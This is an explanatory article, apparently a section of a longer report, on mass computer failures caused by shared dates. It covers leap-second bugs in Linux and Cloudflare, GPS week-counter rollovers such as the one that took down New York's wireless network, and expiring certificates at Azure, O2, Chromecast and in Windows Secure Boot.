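The year 2000 came only once, so nobody can check what would have happened without the repairs. Leap seconds have come 27 times since 1972, and after each one people repaired what had broken and waited for the next, which makes leap seconds a repeated test of fix on failure. The 25th, on 30 June 2012, still disrupted Reddit, LinkedIn and check-in desks at the airline Qantas, although timekeepers had announced it about six months earlier.

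### Why a minute can have 61 seconds

A second was originally 1/86,400 of an average solar day. *Leaping Seconds* (Huston, 2012) explains that scientists redefined it in 1967 as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom, because the Earth does not turn steadily enough. Over the last 20 years, the average solar day has been about 0.6 milliseconds longer than 24 hours, according to Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026). At that rate, a clock that counts atomic seconds gets a full second ahead of the Earth in about four and a half years. This happens even if the days don't keep getting longer, because the same small excess adds up every day.

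UTC, the official time, counts atomic seconds and is the legal basis for timekeeping in many countries, as ITU's *Resolution 655* notes. Since 1972 it has also had to stay within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the Earth's rotation. When the gap approaches that limit, the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service adds a leap second to UTC, in practice always at the end of June or December. It announces this in Bulletin C, usually in early January for June and early July for December. It can't give much more notice because the Earth's rotation is too irregular to predict further ahead. There were nine leap seconds in the eight years from 1972 to 1979, but none in the seven years before the end of 2005.

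On the day, the clock goes from 23:59:59 to 23:59:60 and only then to 00:00:00. Many programs have no way to represent a sixty-first second. Linux and related systems use Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970 and gives every day exactly 86,400 of them. This makes it easy to turn the count into a date, but leaves no number for the extra second. Linux therefore sets its clock back and uses one number twice:

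| UTC, 30 June 2012 | Unix time | What a Linux clock shows |
|---|---|---|
| 23:59:58 | 1341100798 | 23:59:58 |
| 23:59:59 | 1341100799 | 23:59:59 |
| 23:59:60 | 1341100799 | 23:59:59 |
| 00:00:00 (1 July) | 1341100800 | 00:00:00 |

Suppose a program starts a job at 23:59:59.8 and finishes it 0.3 seconds later, at 23:59:60.1. The Linux clock then shows 23:59:59.1, so the program calculates that the job took −0.7 seconds.

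### The Linux fault of 2012

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, keeps the time of day in one part of its code and runs timers in another. The timer code has a steady counter that never jumps, and adds an offset to convert the count into the time of day. Whenever the clock changes, the kernel should update this offset. Stultz (2012), a kernel developer, explained in a message to the Linux mailing list on 1 July that it had not done so for the leap second. The fault developed like this:

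1. At the leap second, the kernel set its clock back by one second.
2. The timer code kept its old offset, so its time was now one second ahead of the clock.
3. Ten seconds after midnight, say, a program started a wait that should end at 00:00:10.1. By the timer code's time it was already 00:00:11, so the wait ended immediately.
4. The program found that nothing had happened yet and started another short wait, which also ended immediately.

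The program then repeated this loop without pause, using all of the processor's time. Only waits of less than a second caused the loop. A five-second wait ended after four seconds, which most users would not notice. This is why some programs on a machine went wrong while others seemed fine.

Jan Engelhardt described the symptoms in the e-mail thread *Leap second insertion causes futex to repeatedly timeout* (2012) at 2:57 a.m. central European time, less than an hour after the leap second. A futex is a mechanism that parts of a program use to wait for one another. Another user replied with a log showing that the kernel had inserted the leap second successfully. *Fix for leapsecond caused hrtimer/futex issue* (2012), the covering note for a correction to the kernel, lists Java, the database MySQL, and Mozilla's Firefox browser and Thunderbird mail program among the affected programs.

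Somebits' *leap second 2012* reports that restarting an affected program did not help, because the wrong offset was in the kernel. A single command fixed the problem by setting the clock to the time it already showed, which made the kernel update the offset.

### From servers to check-in desks

Reddit crashed, according to a Smithsonian article quoted in Slashdot's *World's Timekeepers Vote to Eliminate the Leap Second* (2026). Huston also lists LinkedIn, Foursquare, Yelp and Opera among the online services that had trouble. An Australian internet provider reported that many of its network switches seized up over the next two hours, though it is not clear that the switches had the same fault.

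A leap second comes at the same instant everywhere, so the one that came at 1 a.m. on Sunday in London came at 10 a.m. in Sydney, when the airport was busy. Qantas used Altea, an airline system that the company Amadeus ran on its own computers. iTnews had reported delayed flights and chaos at check-in desks across Australia, and its article *Qantas outage pinpointed on leap second Linux bug* says Amadeus confirmed that the Linux fault had caused the outage. The leap second was a shared trigger for Linux machines around the world, but the failure reached Qantas as a cascade from Amadeus's computers.

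Unrelated companies had trouble within hours because they all used the same free operating system. Most people probably noticed nothing, and these accounts include no count of the machines that went wrong. Huston thought an Australian tabloid's headline about "Global Chaos" was somewhat over the top.

### Why the leap second of 2008 had not exposed the fault

Linux machines had also crashed at the previous leap second, on 31 December 2008. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Developers Tracking Down New Year's Eve Leap Second Issue* reports that a developer, Linas Vepstas, compiled 53 cases. The machines stopped responding to the network, left no error messages and stayed down until someone switched them off and on. Administrators volunteered these reports in an online discussion, so the real number was probably higher.

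The cause was a deadlock, in which a program waits for something that cannot happen until the program itself continues. According to an analysis that Huston quotes, the kernel locked its clock while it added the leap second, then wrote a line in the system log to record the change. Writing the line could wake another program, and in some conditions the kernel had to read the current time to do this. It could not read the time until the lock was released, and it could not release the lock until it had finished writing to the log, so the machine froze.

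Fixing this deadlock did not fix the timers. The timer fault came from a 2007 repair, in which kernel developers removed the step that updated the offset after a leap second because that step could freeze the machine. The only side effect they expected was that a timer might run a second late if timekeepers ever removed a second. They missed the effect of adding a second, which timekeepers had done at every leap second so far.

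After that change, the only leap second that could have revealed the fault before 2012 was in 2008, when many servers were probably still running older kernels. The fault also affected only high-resolution timers, which became common as new machines came with the hardware for them. By 2012, far more computers met all the conditions for the fault.

Some machines froze completely in 2012 too, because of another deadlock. Newer versions of the kernel already had a fix for it. In a message of July 2012, more than two weeks after the leap second, Stultz explained that he had not thought version 3.0 needed the fix, but had changed his mind after spending a weekend trying to reproduce the freezes.

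The warning gave administrators the date but didn't identify which programs to check. Even a careful rehearsal could have missed the main fault, because the clock was correct after midnight. To find it, a tester would have had to run ordinary software such as MySQL through a simulated leap second and measure how much processor time it used.

Huston points out that programmers find a bug more easily the more often it has a chance to appear. The 13 years up to June 2012 had only three leap seconds, and programmers kept changing the rest of the kernel in between. In a message that Bhargava (2012) answered on the mailing list, Jan Ceuleers similarly referred to "an unfortunate history" of leap-second bugs and asked for a mechanism simple enough to keep working while the code around it changed. Fix on failure had removed the 2008 deadlock, but it could not find a fault that had not yet caused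 a failure.

### Cloudflare's negative number

The leap second at the end of 2016 exposed a fault in a different kind of program at Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for other organisations' websites. In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming traces the failure to a belief that time cannot go backwards.

Before a browser can open a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory. Some Cloudflare customers gave the company their server's name instead of its address, so Cloudflare had to look up the address itself. It ran several lookup servers in each data centre, and a program called RRDNS favoured the fastest. RRDNS timed each lookup by subtracting the start time from the end time.

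A lookup normally took a few milliseconds. If the clock went back one second during a 5-millisecond lookup, the measured time was 5 − 1,000 = −995 milliseconds. RRDNS combined each measurement with earlier ones, and after a few measurements the combined figure could fall below zero. RRDNS then passed this figure to a random-number routine that crashes if its input is negative. Having several lookup servers did not help, because the fault was in the code that chose between them.

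At the peak, the failure affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, and less than 1% of web requests resulted in an error. Strowes, in *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second*, gives the first figure as 0.2% of CNAME queries, the type that needed the extra lookup. Cloudflare reports it as a share of all its DNS queries, so the failure rate among CNAME queries must have been higher.

Engineers confirmed the problem at 00:34 UTC. They tried a correction on one machine at 00:55 and in one data centre at 01:03, and started sending it everywhere at 01:48. The effects ended at 06:45. The correction changed a single character so that the program discarded its measurements if the clock had gone backwards.

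Cisco also published a fault report for some versions of its network software. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* commented, "It should not have been a surprise, yet we still see failing systems." The problem with subtracting clock times was well known by then, but a programmer who had read about the Linux faults of 2008 and 2012 had no particular reason to check code that measures how fast a server answers.

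### Spreading the second over a day

Some of Google's groups of servers had stopped accepting work at the leap second of 2005, according to Huston. Before the next one, its engineers decided to protect programs by adjusting the clocks rather than hunting for bugs in the kernel. Computers already make small, frequent corrections to their clocks using the Network Time Protocol, which lets them compare their time with a time server's. Google made its time servers run slightly slow for a while before the leap second, a technique called smearing. Its computers were therefore a full second behind when the leap second arrived, and they showed an ordinary 23:59:59 during 23:59:60.

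A smear can also be centred on the leap second, for example by running for 24 hours from noon to noon. During that time 86,401 seconds pass, but the smeared clock counts only 86,400, so each of its seconds lasts

86,401 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1.0000116 seconds.

The clock loses about 11.6 microseconds every second. An ordinary computer clock can easily be wrong by that much anyway, so programs can cope with it. The smeared clock never repeats a second or goes backwards, but for most of the day it disagrees with UTC:

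| UTC | Smeared clock compared with UTC |
|---|---|
| Noon before the leap second | The same |
| 18:00 | 0.25 seconds behind |
| Just before the leap second | 0.5 seconds behind |
| Just after the leap second | 0.5 seconds ahead |
| 06:00 | 0.25 seconds ahead |
| Noon after the leap second | The same |

Smearing causes trouble when smeared and unsmeared computers exchange times. Suppose an unsmeared machine sends a message at 23:59:50.00, and a smeared one receives it 0.02 seconds later. The second machine's clock shows about 23:59:49.52, so the message appears to have arrived almost half a second before it was sent. A program that subtracts the two times gets a negative number, just as Cloudflare's did. An unsmeared clock goes back only once, but the two machines would disagree by more than a tenth of a second for over 19 hours, from about 14:24 until 09:36 the next morning.

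Two smeared clocks can also disagree if they use different methods. Google's early method removed the whole second before midnight, while the noon-to-noon method has removed only half of it by then, so clocks using the two methods would be half a second apart just before the leap second. Smearing is therefore safe within a company that controls all its clocks, but companies that exchange exact times have to agree on a method, much as firms that exchanged two-digit years had to agree on a pivot. Google and Meta both smear, and according to Slashdot, companies that do so have long lobbied for an end to leap seconds.

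### The decision to end leap seconds

In 2005, the United States proposed abolishing leap seconds. Countries still could not agree in January 2012, five months before the Linux failures. Huston reports that France, Italy, Japan, Mexico and the United States favoured abolition, while Canada, China, Germany and Britain opposed it.

Governments reached a decision ten years later, in 2022, at the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where they agree on units of measurement. *Resolution 4*, published by the conference's permanent bureau, the BIPM, records their agreement to raise the 0.9-second limit in or before 2035. They asked for a new limit that would let UTC run without interruption for at least a century.

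The Earth's rotation had sped up, and timekeepers might need the first negative leap second, which would take clocks from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00. 许 (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a Chinese news report on the decision to abolish leap seconds, says experts put the chance of one at 30% by 2035. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a March 2026 meeting, gives this risk as the reason for bringing the change forward by about eight years.

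On 15 October 2026 the conference voted to raise the limit to one hour from 20 May 2027. The leap second of 31 December 2016 is now the last, according to *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'* (Dickinson, 2026).

Huston gives a long-term trend in which the day gets 1.7 milliseconds longer every century. If that continues, UTC will get an hour ahead of the Earth in about 1,000 years. If the excess stayed at its present 0.6 milliseconds a day, that would take over 16,000 years.

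Experts disagreed about how dangerous a negative leap second would have been. Darryl Veitch, who leads a timing laboratory at the University of Technology Sydney, said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that the software for it "has never been tested". Others expected little trouble. Most of the faults described here would have been milder. If the Linux timers had missed a negative leap second, they would have run a second late, and short waits would not have turned into endless loops. Cloudflare's 5-millisecond lookup would have appeared to take 1,005 milliseconds, which could have made a good server look slow but would not have crashed the program. But a job scheduled for exactly 23:59:59 might never have started. The leap seconds of 2008, 2012 and 2016 each exposed faults that earlier ones had not, even though programmers had more than 20 previous examples to learn from. It would have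 been hard to be confident about a negative leap second, which had never happened before.

Nobody could cancel the year 2000, so people had to repair computers or wait for them to fail. Leap seconds are a human rule, so governments could drop them, which protected even the machines that nobody had checked. But some systems rely on the old rule. Certain radio stations broadcast the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation in a code that only allows values from −0.9 to 0.9 seconds. According to the BIPM minutes, some stations will stop sending the figure once it exceeds one second, and others are updating the code and have until 2040 to finish. Some countries also have critical systems that can't tolerate a difference of an hour. The owners of such systems have much more time than the administrators of 2012 did, because the difference grows by only a fraction of a second a year.

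## What happened when the GPS week counter returned to zero?

Timekeepers could announce a leap second only about six months ahead. Rollovers of the GPS week counter are much easier to predict, because the counter's format has not changed since the count began in January 1980. The rollover of 6 April 2019 still brought down New York City's government wireless network, which took the city 11 days to restore fully.

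### Ten binary digits for the week

GPS satellites broadcast a week number, counted from 6 January 1980, and the time since that week began. Each receiver converts these into a calendar date. In the original civil signal, the week number has ten binary digits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and then returns to 0. A full cycle lasts 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years.

The counter rolled over on 21 August 1999 and 6 April 2019. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* gives the next date as 20 November 2038, ten months after a separate limit in Unix time. Newer GPS signals carry a message with a 13-bit week number, which covers 8,192 weeks, or about 157 years, and will not roll over until 2137. Only receivers built to read the new message benefit, and Edge (2021) noted in *A GPSD time warp* that some satellites did not send it yet.

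A rollover rarely disrupts navigation, because a receiver calculates its position from tiny time differences between signals and hardly needs the date. It causes problems in equipment that uses GPS as a clock or calendar. Powers (2017), in *Timing Criticality & GPS 1024 Week Rollover*, lists mobile phone networks, which need time accurate to a millionth of a second, as well as power grids and banks.

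### How a receiver works out the year

A broadcast week number of 0 could mean the week beginning 6 January 1980, 22 August 1999, 7 April 2019 or 21 November 2038. The receiver has to supply the missing information itself. Manufacturers often do this by fixing a start week in the firmware, the software built into the device. The receiver then picks the one week in the next 1,024 that matches the broadcast number. This is windowing, applied to weeks instead of years. If *R* is the start week and *b* is the broadcast number, the receiver calculates

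week = *R* + ((*b* − *R*) mod 1,024)

where "mod 1,024" means the remainder after dividing by 1,024.

The receiver maker u-blox published the start weeks of its firmware in Lu (2019), *GPS week number roll-over workaround for u-blox GNSS receivers*. The oldest listed version starts at week 1,460 and the newest at week 1,936. On 15 August 2027 the true week will be 2,484, and the satellites will broadcast 436 (2,484 − 2 × 1,024). The older firmware can only produce weeks 1,460 to 2,483, so it will read 436 as week 1,460, in December 2007. The newer firmware covers weeks 1,936 to 2,959, so it will correctly read 436 as week 2,484.

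| | Older firmware | Newer firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the window | 30 December 2007 | 12 February 2017 |
| Last correct date | 14 August 2027 | 27 September 2036 |
| Date shown on 15 August 2027 | 30 December 2007 | 15 August 2027 |
| Date shown on 28 September 2036 | 12 February 2017 | 12 February 2017 |

The two products fail nine years apart, both before the official rollover in 2038. By then their dates are already 1,024 weeks behind, and the rollover makes no difference. The example assumes that the receiver uses only GPS, since other satellite systems can supply the right date.

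### Failures on unofficial dates

Because manufacturers choose different start weeks, failures occur on different dates. The US National Data Buoy Center's *Effects of GPS Rollover on Weather Buoys and C-MAN Stations* shows this within one agency. The center expected failures at some of its coastal stations in April 2019, 23 of its 106 weather buoys in July 2019, its tropical ocean buoys in 2021 and its tsunami buoys in 2023.

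When receivers fail on different dates, repair crews avoid a rush, but owners can't look up the dates in a calendar. A public warning about 6 April 2019 did not cover a receiver due to fail that July. Powers lists receivers that failed in December 2014, twice in 2016 and in July 2017. Before the July 2017 failure, the manufacturer had posted a notice that owners should update their firmware, but many did not check.

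A receiver that gets through an official rollover can still fail later. The Auto Channel's *GPS Rollover a Non-Issue for Products Incorporating Motorola GPS* (1999) carried Motorola's announcement that its Oncore receivers seemed to have come through the August rollover without trouble. According to Powers, some Oncore receivers with older firmware failed on 14 August 2016. That was exactly 1,024 weeks after 29 December 1996, so the 1,024-week window their firmware used to work out dates probably began then. Such a window would have covered the August 1999 rollover and run out on the day they failed.

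All copies of one product still fail together. In January 2022 the date on the navigation systems in several Honda models built between 2006 and 2012 jumped back to May 2002. American Honda's *Clock Repair Procedure* (2022) told dealers that they could not correct the date, but that the clock would accept GPS time again after 17 August. Ducklin's *Honda cars in flashback to 2002* (2022) repeats a car owner's likely explanation: the clock may have rejected any year before 2003, and the faulty calendar reached 1 January 2003 on 17 August 2022.

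Meinberg's *GPS Week Number Rollover* describes a safer design that the timing equipment maker uses in its own receivers. Each receiver stores a longer week number, adds one to it every week, and has a battery to keep the date while the power is off. A receiver loses track of the cycle only if its battery fails, and someone can then set the date by hand. Because batteries wear out at different times, the design also removes the shared trigger that could make many receivers fail at once.

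### New York's wireless network

The New York City Wireless Network, or NYCWiN, connected police, fire and other departments by radio. The city ordered it after the attacks of September 2001, and it had run since 2009 without a network-wide failure. Officials had promised unusual reliability, and the 2008 plans included 400 radio sites, backup generators, several separate fibre routes and two control centres that could each do the whole job. But the duplicated equipment didn't help with the rollover, because every site got the time from GPS receivers whose outdated firmware could not handle it.

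The sites had to keep the same time to pass connections to one another. At the rollover, 7:59 p.m. in New York, the control centre began to receive alerts that sites had lost their GPS lock. The sites kept running for a while on stored time and location data. As that data expired, they fell out of sync and went down one by one during the night. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned, says the failure affected about ten agencies.

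The city lost its connection to traffic lights at 12,389 intersections, though the lights kept their power. Officials would not know a light had failed unless somebody reported it, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* (2019). About three dozen police number-plate readers could not send data, and the payroll system had trouble. Mayor Bill de Blasio said the failure had no serious impact, the Associated Press (2019) reported. One reason may be that the police and fire departments had already begun moving critical systems to commercial networks.

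The city had a year's warning. The Department of Homeland Security's *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event* had reported that some devices failed in tests and urged owners to find out whether they relied on GPS for time, ask the manufacturers about their devices and install the latest firmware. Corrected firmware for New York's receivers was on sale before the rollover, so these steps would probably have prevented the failure.

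Northrop Grumman, the defence company that built the network, was also responsible for supporting it. Its staff would have had to visit every site to install the update, and Gartner found that nobody had offered the city this option. Gartner also found no regular, organised discussion of such risks between the company and the city's technology, cybersecurity and emergency departments. The company knew the equipment and should have proposed the update, but the city could also have asked about it. Gartner did not examine the contracts to determine who was legally responsible, and it was working for one of the parties.

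The network was also close to retirement. It cost over $40 million a year to run, and the city had asked agencies to leave it by June 2019, two months after the rollover. New work on it must have seemed like poor value. But the move was running late, and the city now expected the last agencies to leave in June 2020. Gartner's first finding was that the slow replacement had left the city dependent on ageing technology.

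The site visits probably explain most of the slow recovery. If the network had the planned 400 sites, crews had to restore about 36 a day to finish in 11 days. If they had started when the federal warning came out, eight a week would have been enough. Better clocks at the sites could also have given crews more time. Powers says a rubidium clock can stay accurate to about a millionth of a second for up to a week without GPS, whereas New York's sites began failing within hours.

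The city did not acknowledge the cause until the following Tuesday. Its technology department then blamed "a worldwide GPS system update", according to Government Technology's *Avoidable Outage Continues to Plague NYC Wireless Network*. But the satellites had worked exactly as specified.

### Aircraft, weather stations and Antarctica

Simple Flying's *Multiple Boeing 787's Get Grounded In China Due To GPS Issue* (2019) reports that Chinese airlines grounded at least 15 Boeing 787s while they waited for a software fix. Inside GNSS reports that up to 15 flights were delayed or cancelled in China and one in Amsterdam. A later count reached at least 30 flights. According to *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7* (Inglis, 2019), the affected planes shared Honeywell's flight management and navigation software, which Boeing's 777s also used. Three days before the rollover, the FAA, the American aviation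 regulator, had told operators that certified receivers should handle the rollover, but that it could not rule out that some equipment was non-compliant.

The National Data Buoy Center knew which of its equipment would fail but didn't have time to repair it all. It had found faulty receivers at 29 of its 45 coastal stations, many of which staff could reach only by boat or aircraft, and it repaired ten. Eos reported that the other 19 went off the air, including five around Cook Inlet in Alaska, where forecasters had little other data for small fishing boats. Some outages could last until November, according to GPS World's *Fallout from GPS rollover includes NOAA, Samsung, NYC, Boeing*. The center had identified the problem only two months before the rollover, in winter. If it had started when the Department of Homeland Security sent its warning, it would have had a whole summer to visit the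 stations.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology could not launch weather balloons for a day or more from 8 April because of a problem with the GPS-equipped instruments they carry. Inside GNSS still described the rollover as relatively trouble-free, given the millions of receivers in use around the world.

That judgement came within a week, before some of the failures had appeared. *The Impact and Resolution of the GPS Week Number Rollover* (Coyle, Clauer and colleagues, 2020) describes six unattended research stations in Antarctica. On 6 April one station failed to send its data, and the next day none could connect. The researchers suspected the rollover, but restarting the server at their university seemed to fix the problem. In November, when the stations should have restarted after their winter shutdown, four stopped working.

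Each station had a watchdog, a timer meant to act after two hours without successful communication. It measured elapsed time by subtracting its starting time from the current time. The faulty GPS date set the computer's clock back by about two decades, which made the result negative. The watchdog would not have acted for another 19.6 years and two hours. In January 2020 a team landed at one station for about 30 minutes and cut the cable to the GPS antenna. The station was back in contact before the team returned to base. The researchers reached the others by satellite that October, with a script that had about 20 seconds to spare before the GPS date could stop the station again.

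### Why 1999 was quieter

Quiggin has cited the smooth rollover of August 1999 in support of fix on failure. Energy Daily's *Smooth Rollover Highlights Value Of Y2K Planning* (1999) reports that the US Air Force had prepared carefully, and that its staff tested receivers and kept watch through the night without finding a failure. The Coast Guard received a few reports of wrong dates or a temporary loss of tracking.

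Civilian users had prepared much less. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *I Said Turn RIGHT, Fool!* (1999) points out that the rollover had no conferences, books or consultants of its own, yet there were virtually no problems in the United States. The age of the equipment therefore explains most of the lack of problems better than preparation does. GPS had been fully operational only since 1995, so most receivers were probably a few years old, and any with a window that began in the 1990s would have handled the 1999 rollover automatically. Many owners also used GPS only to find their position.

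Japan was the exception. About 5 million cars there had GPS navigation, and Tech Monitor reports that 340,000 of the units were an old type that could not handle the rollover. Pioneer had made 270,000 of these. It had known about the fault for a year but had persuaded only 150,000 owners to bring their units in for repair. On the Sunday it received 2,000 calls from drivers whose units had stopped working or showed the wrong location. *cheap GPS* (Donelan, 1999), written that night, quotes an estimate of 95,000 affected units in Japan.

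Pioneer's recall repaired some units of an affected type and not others, which provides something close to the comparison that is missing for Y2K. Unrepaired units failed, so the recall almost certainly spared many thousands of drivers the same trouble. The harm it prevented was small, though, because a driver could use a paper map. The recall therefore supports the claim that repairs worked, but Quiggin is right that most users managed without them.

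### Users who did not know they depended on GPS

Rhodes (1999) told Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* that some organisations might not know that their communications networks used GPS receivers to keep time. A network that lost its timing could lose data or fail completely, and the trouble could spread to other networks.

In September 2017, the Air Force made a small change to the form of one timing value in the GPS signal, and several thousand receivers failed because their makers had not followed the specification. Most of them belonged to emergency services in Japan and Korea, according to RNT Foundation's *Thousands Fail After Air Force GPS Change* (2017), and the Air Force withdrew the change. The foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, also reports that a county in Pennsylvania lost its 911 service because of GPS equipment that nobody had updated (*GPS week rollover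 coming users have responsibilities too*, 2019).

### The gpsd fault of 2021

Even a working GPS receiver can give a computer the wrong date if the software that reads it has a bug. gpsd is a free program that collects data from GPS receivers, and many time servers use it. In October 2019 its maintainer, Gary Miller, added a check meant to catch dates from the wrong GPS cycle. If the week number was above 2,180 and the count of leap seconds was still below 19, the program treated the date as too far in the future and subtracted 1,024 weeks.

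Edge reports that Miller had meant to use the week of 31 December 2022, week 2,242, by which time he expected another leap second, but had miscalculated the number. As a result, gpsd would have moved the date back to March 2002 when week 2,181 began on 24 October 2021. The right number would only have delayed the fault until 1 January 2023, because no leap second came and the count stayed at 18.

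Stephen Williams found the error on 21 July 2021, three months before it would have taken effect. He had copied some of the newer code into his own version of gpsd and was testing the result. Miller corrected the program three days later but did not repair the older releases, because the project had too few volunteers to maintain them. Administrators therefore had to install the new version or rely on their operating system's distributor to add the correction.

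Word of the fault spread slowly. Zeimetz (2021), a Debian developer, forwarded Miller's warning to a security mailing list and suggested an official vulnerability number because gpsd was so widely used. In reply to a forum warning by Marco (2021), *NTP (GPSd)*, another operator wrote that they had installed the corrected version without noticing the fault, since the release announcement did not mention it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA published its warning to operators of critical infrastructure, *GPS Daemon (GPSD) Rollover Bug* (2021), on Thursday 21 October, three days before the fault was due to take effect.

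## Which shared dates cause mass failures, and which pass quietly?

Many programs contain a date on purpose, unlike gpsd, where the date was a mistake. A digital certificate lets one computer check another's identity, or check who made a piece of software. Its issuer gives it an expiry date so that nobody trusts an old key forever. If every copy of a product carries the same certificate, it expires in all of them at once. Expired certificates caused several of the largest synchronized failures since 2012, but when the ones on most older Windows PCs expired in 2026, the PCs kept working.

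### A certificate for a day that did not exist

On 29 February 2012, Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, began marking healthy servers as broken. Customers of the service rent virtual machines, simulated computers that run on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012*, a program in each new virtual machine first had to create a certificate, so that the server could send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. The certificate was meant to last a year, and the program calculated its end date by adding one to the year. On leap day this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the program failed and shut down. The trouble then spread:

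1. The server waited 25 minutes to hear from the program, then restarted the virtual machine.
2. After three such waits, or 75 minutes, the server reported that its own hardware was faulty.
3. The software in charge of that cluster of about 1,000 servers took the server out of use and moved its virtual machines elsewhere.
4. Each of them needed a new certificate in its new place and couldn't create one, so the next server also appeared faulty.

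Virtual machines that were already running had valid certificates and would have been safe if they had stayed where they were. But the automatic recovery system moved machines to other servers, so a fault in new machines cascaded to old ones. A safety limit stopped the moves once too many servers in a cluster looked faulty.

The fault began at midnight UTC, and engineers identified it at 02:38. At 02:55 they stopped customers worldwide from starting or changing applications, which Microsoft had never done before. Eurasia Review's *Microsoft’s Azure Cloud Infrastructure Suffers Serious Outage* reports that Microsoft estimated at 05:00 that the fault had affected less than 3.8% of hosted services. Microsoft made that estimate before a rushed correction cut off every virtual machine in seven clusters. It did not report all services healthy until 10:15 the next day, more than 34 hours after the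 fault began.

Azure had a simpler certificate failure a year later. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* reports that its storage service stopped accepting encrypted connections on 22 February 2013, while unencrypted ones still worked. According to Microsoft's fuller account, the interruption lasted almost 12 hours and affected all regions. A customer with copies of data in two regions therefore could not reach either copy over an encrypted connection.

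### Certificates that the owners didn't know about

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services, and its 25 million customers were at times unable to make calls or receive messages. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The software tracks phones as they move around the network, and it failed when a certificate in it expired. SoftBank in Japan had an outage too, and Daffron and Quantrill report that more than 11 countries were affected.

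Ericsson had written the certificate into the program and had not told O2. Ofcom found that O2's testing was robust and that O2 could not feasibly have done more to prevent the failure. This finding is a little generous, because a test with the clock set a few years ahead, as companies had done for Y2K, would probably have made the software fail. But it would also have made every ordinary certificate in the test expire, so engineers might have dismissed the result as a false alarm.

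Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) says the expired certificate was in two versions of the software. The Australian operator Telstra also bought from Ericsson but had no trouble, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. Telstra may have run a different version. An operator with a mix of versions might have kept part of its network running.

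O2's outage lasted almost 23 hours, and finding a working fix took about 12 of those hours. O2 then restored services gradually, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network.

Google's second-generation Chromecast, which plugs into a television and plays video from the internet, stopped working for many users on 9 March 2025. Bitdefender links the failure to a ten-year certificate that expired that day. Google's servers could no longer confirm that the devices were genuine, so users saw a message that their device was untrusted.

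Google (2025) told users on 10 March not to reset their devices. Many already had, and some complained that Google's help pages had recommended it. After a reset, the owner couldn't set the device up again. One user mentioned setting the date back to 8 March as a way round this. Google began sending out a repair on 13 March and declared the problem fixed on 17 March, but people who had reset their devices had to wait up to three more days for a new version of the set-up app.

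### Drives that fail together because they started together

In November 2019 the server manufacturer HPE warned customers that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of use (about three years and nine months). According to HPE (2019), neither the drive nor its data could be recovered afterwards. HPE doesn't explain the number, but the firmware probably stored the hours as a 16-bit number with a maximum of 32,767.

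Each drive counts its own hours, so the fault has no worldwide date, but this doesn't help the individual owner much. Servers often spread data over several drives so that it survives if one fails. Whoever builds the server normally switches all its drives on together, and HPE warned that they would then "likely fail nearly simultaneously".

Owners therefore had to install new firmware before the limit, and HPE provided tools to find the affected drives and check their operating hours. Fixes for 12 of the 20 products on its list were not due until the week of 9 December, though HPE said none of these drives would reach the limit before then. NCSC-IE's *HPE SAS SSD Vulnerability* (2019), a warning from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, said on 18 December that some updates had still not arrived.

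In February 2020 a supplier told HPE about another fault, which destroyed drives after 40,000 hours of use. Other companies had sold the same drives. ServeTheHome pointed out that mixing two of the affected models in one server would not help if both had started on the same day. Switching on the second drive a month after the first would have given the owner a month to replace the first before the second failed. BugZero reproduces an HPE notice about a third, unrelated fault at 70,000 hours.

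The discussion site Hacker News probably ran into the 40,000-hour fault in July 2022. Its main server failed and the spare failed soon afterwards, so the site restored its data from backups. According to The Stack, a fix had been available since 2020. In a discussion on Hacker News, the site's hosting company put the age of the failed drives at 39,984 to 40,032 hours. These figures equal 1,666 and 1,668 days, so the company probably calculated them from installation dates. The ages are close to 40,000 hours, but nobody confirmed that the fault caused the failures.

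### Two dates that passed quietly

On 9 September 1999, only programs that wrote the date without zeros, as 9999, were at risk. Some people had expected trouble because programmers used 9999 to mark the end of a file or an unknown date, and a program might confuse the two. But most programs stored dates in six digits, as 090999 or 990909, and neither matches the marker. Some later lists of date bugs include the claim that many systems crashed that day, but they don't name any.

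Taiwan's year 100 was a more realistic danger. Its official calendar counts 1912 as year 1, so 2011 was year 100, and a program with two digits for the year would have read it as 00. This was the same fault as Y2K, but it caused only minor glitches. After Y2K, most people in charge of such systems expected the problem, and many programs already stored three digits, with a leading zero for years below 100. Driving licences with expiry dates after year 100 had also forced some programs to handle three-digit years early.

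Taiwan's experience is some evidence that remediation works, because the fault was real and people had repaired it. The quiet day in 1999 adds very little to that evidence, since few programs could have had the relevant fault.

### Replacing the certificates on Windows PCs

Before Windows loads, a feature called Secure Boot checks that the startup software comes from a trusted source. It relies on certificates in the PC's firmware. Microsoft issued the original ones in 2011, and according to Notebookcheck, their expiry dates are 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

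Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls the certificate replacement one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the history of Windows PCs. Almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates. Microsoft sent them to older PCs in stages through its monthly updates, using diagnostic data to judge which machines were ready. Some PCs needed new firmware from their manufacturer first. Windows 10 PCs got the certificates only if their owners had signed up for extended support.

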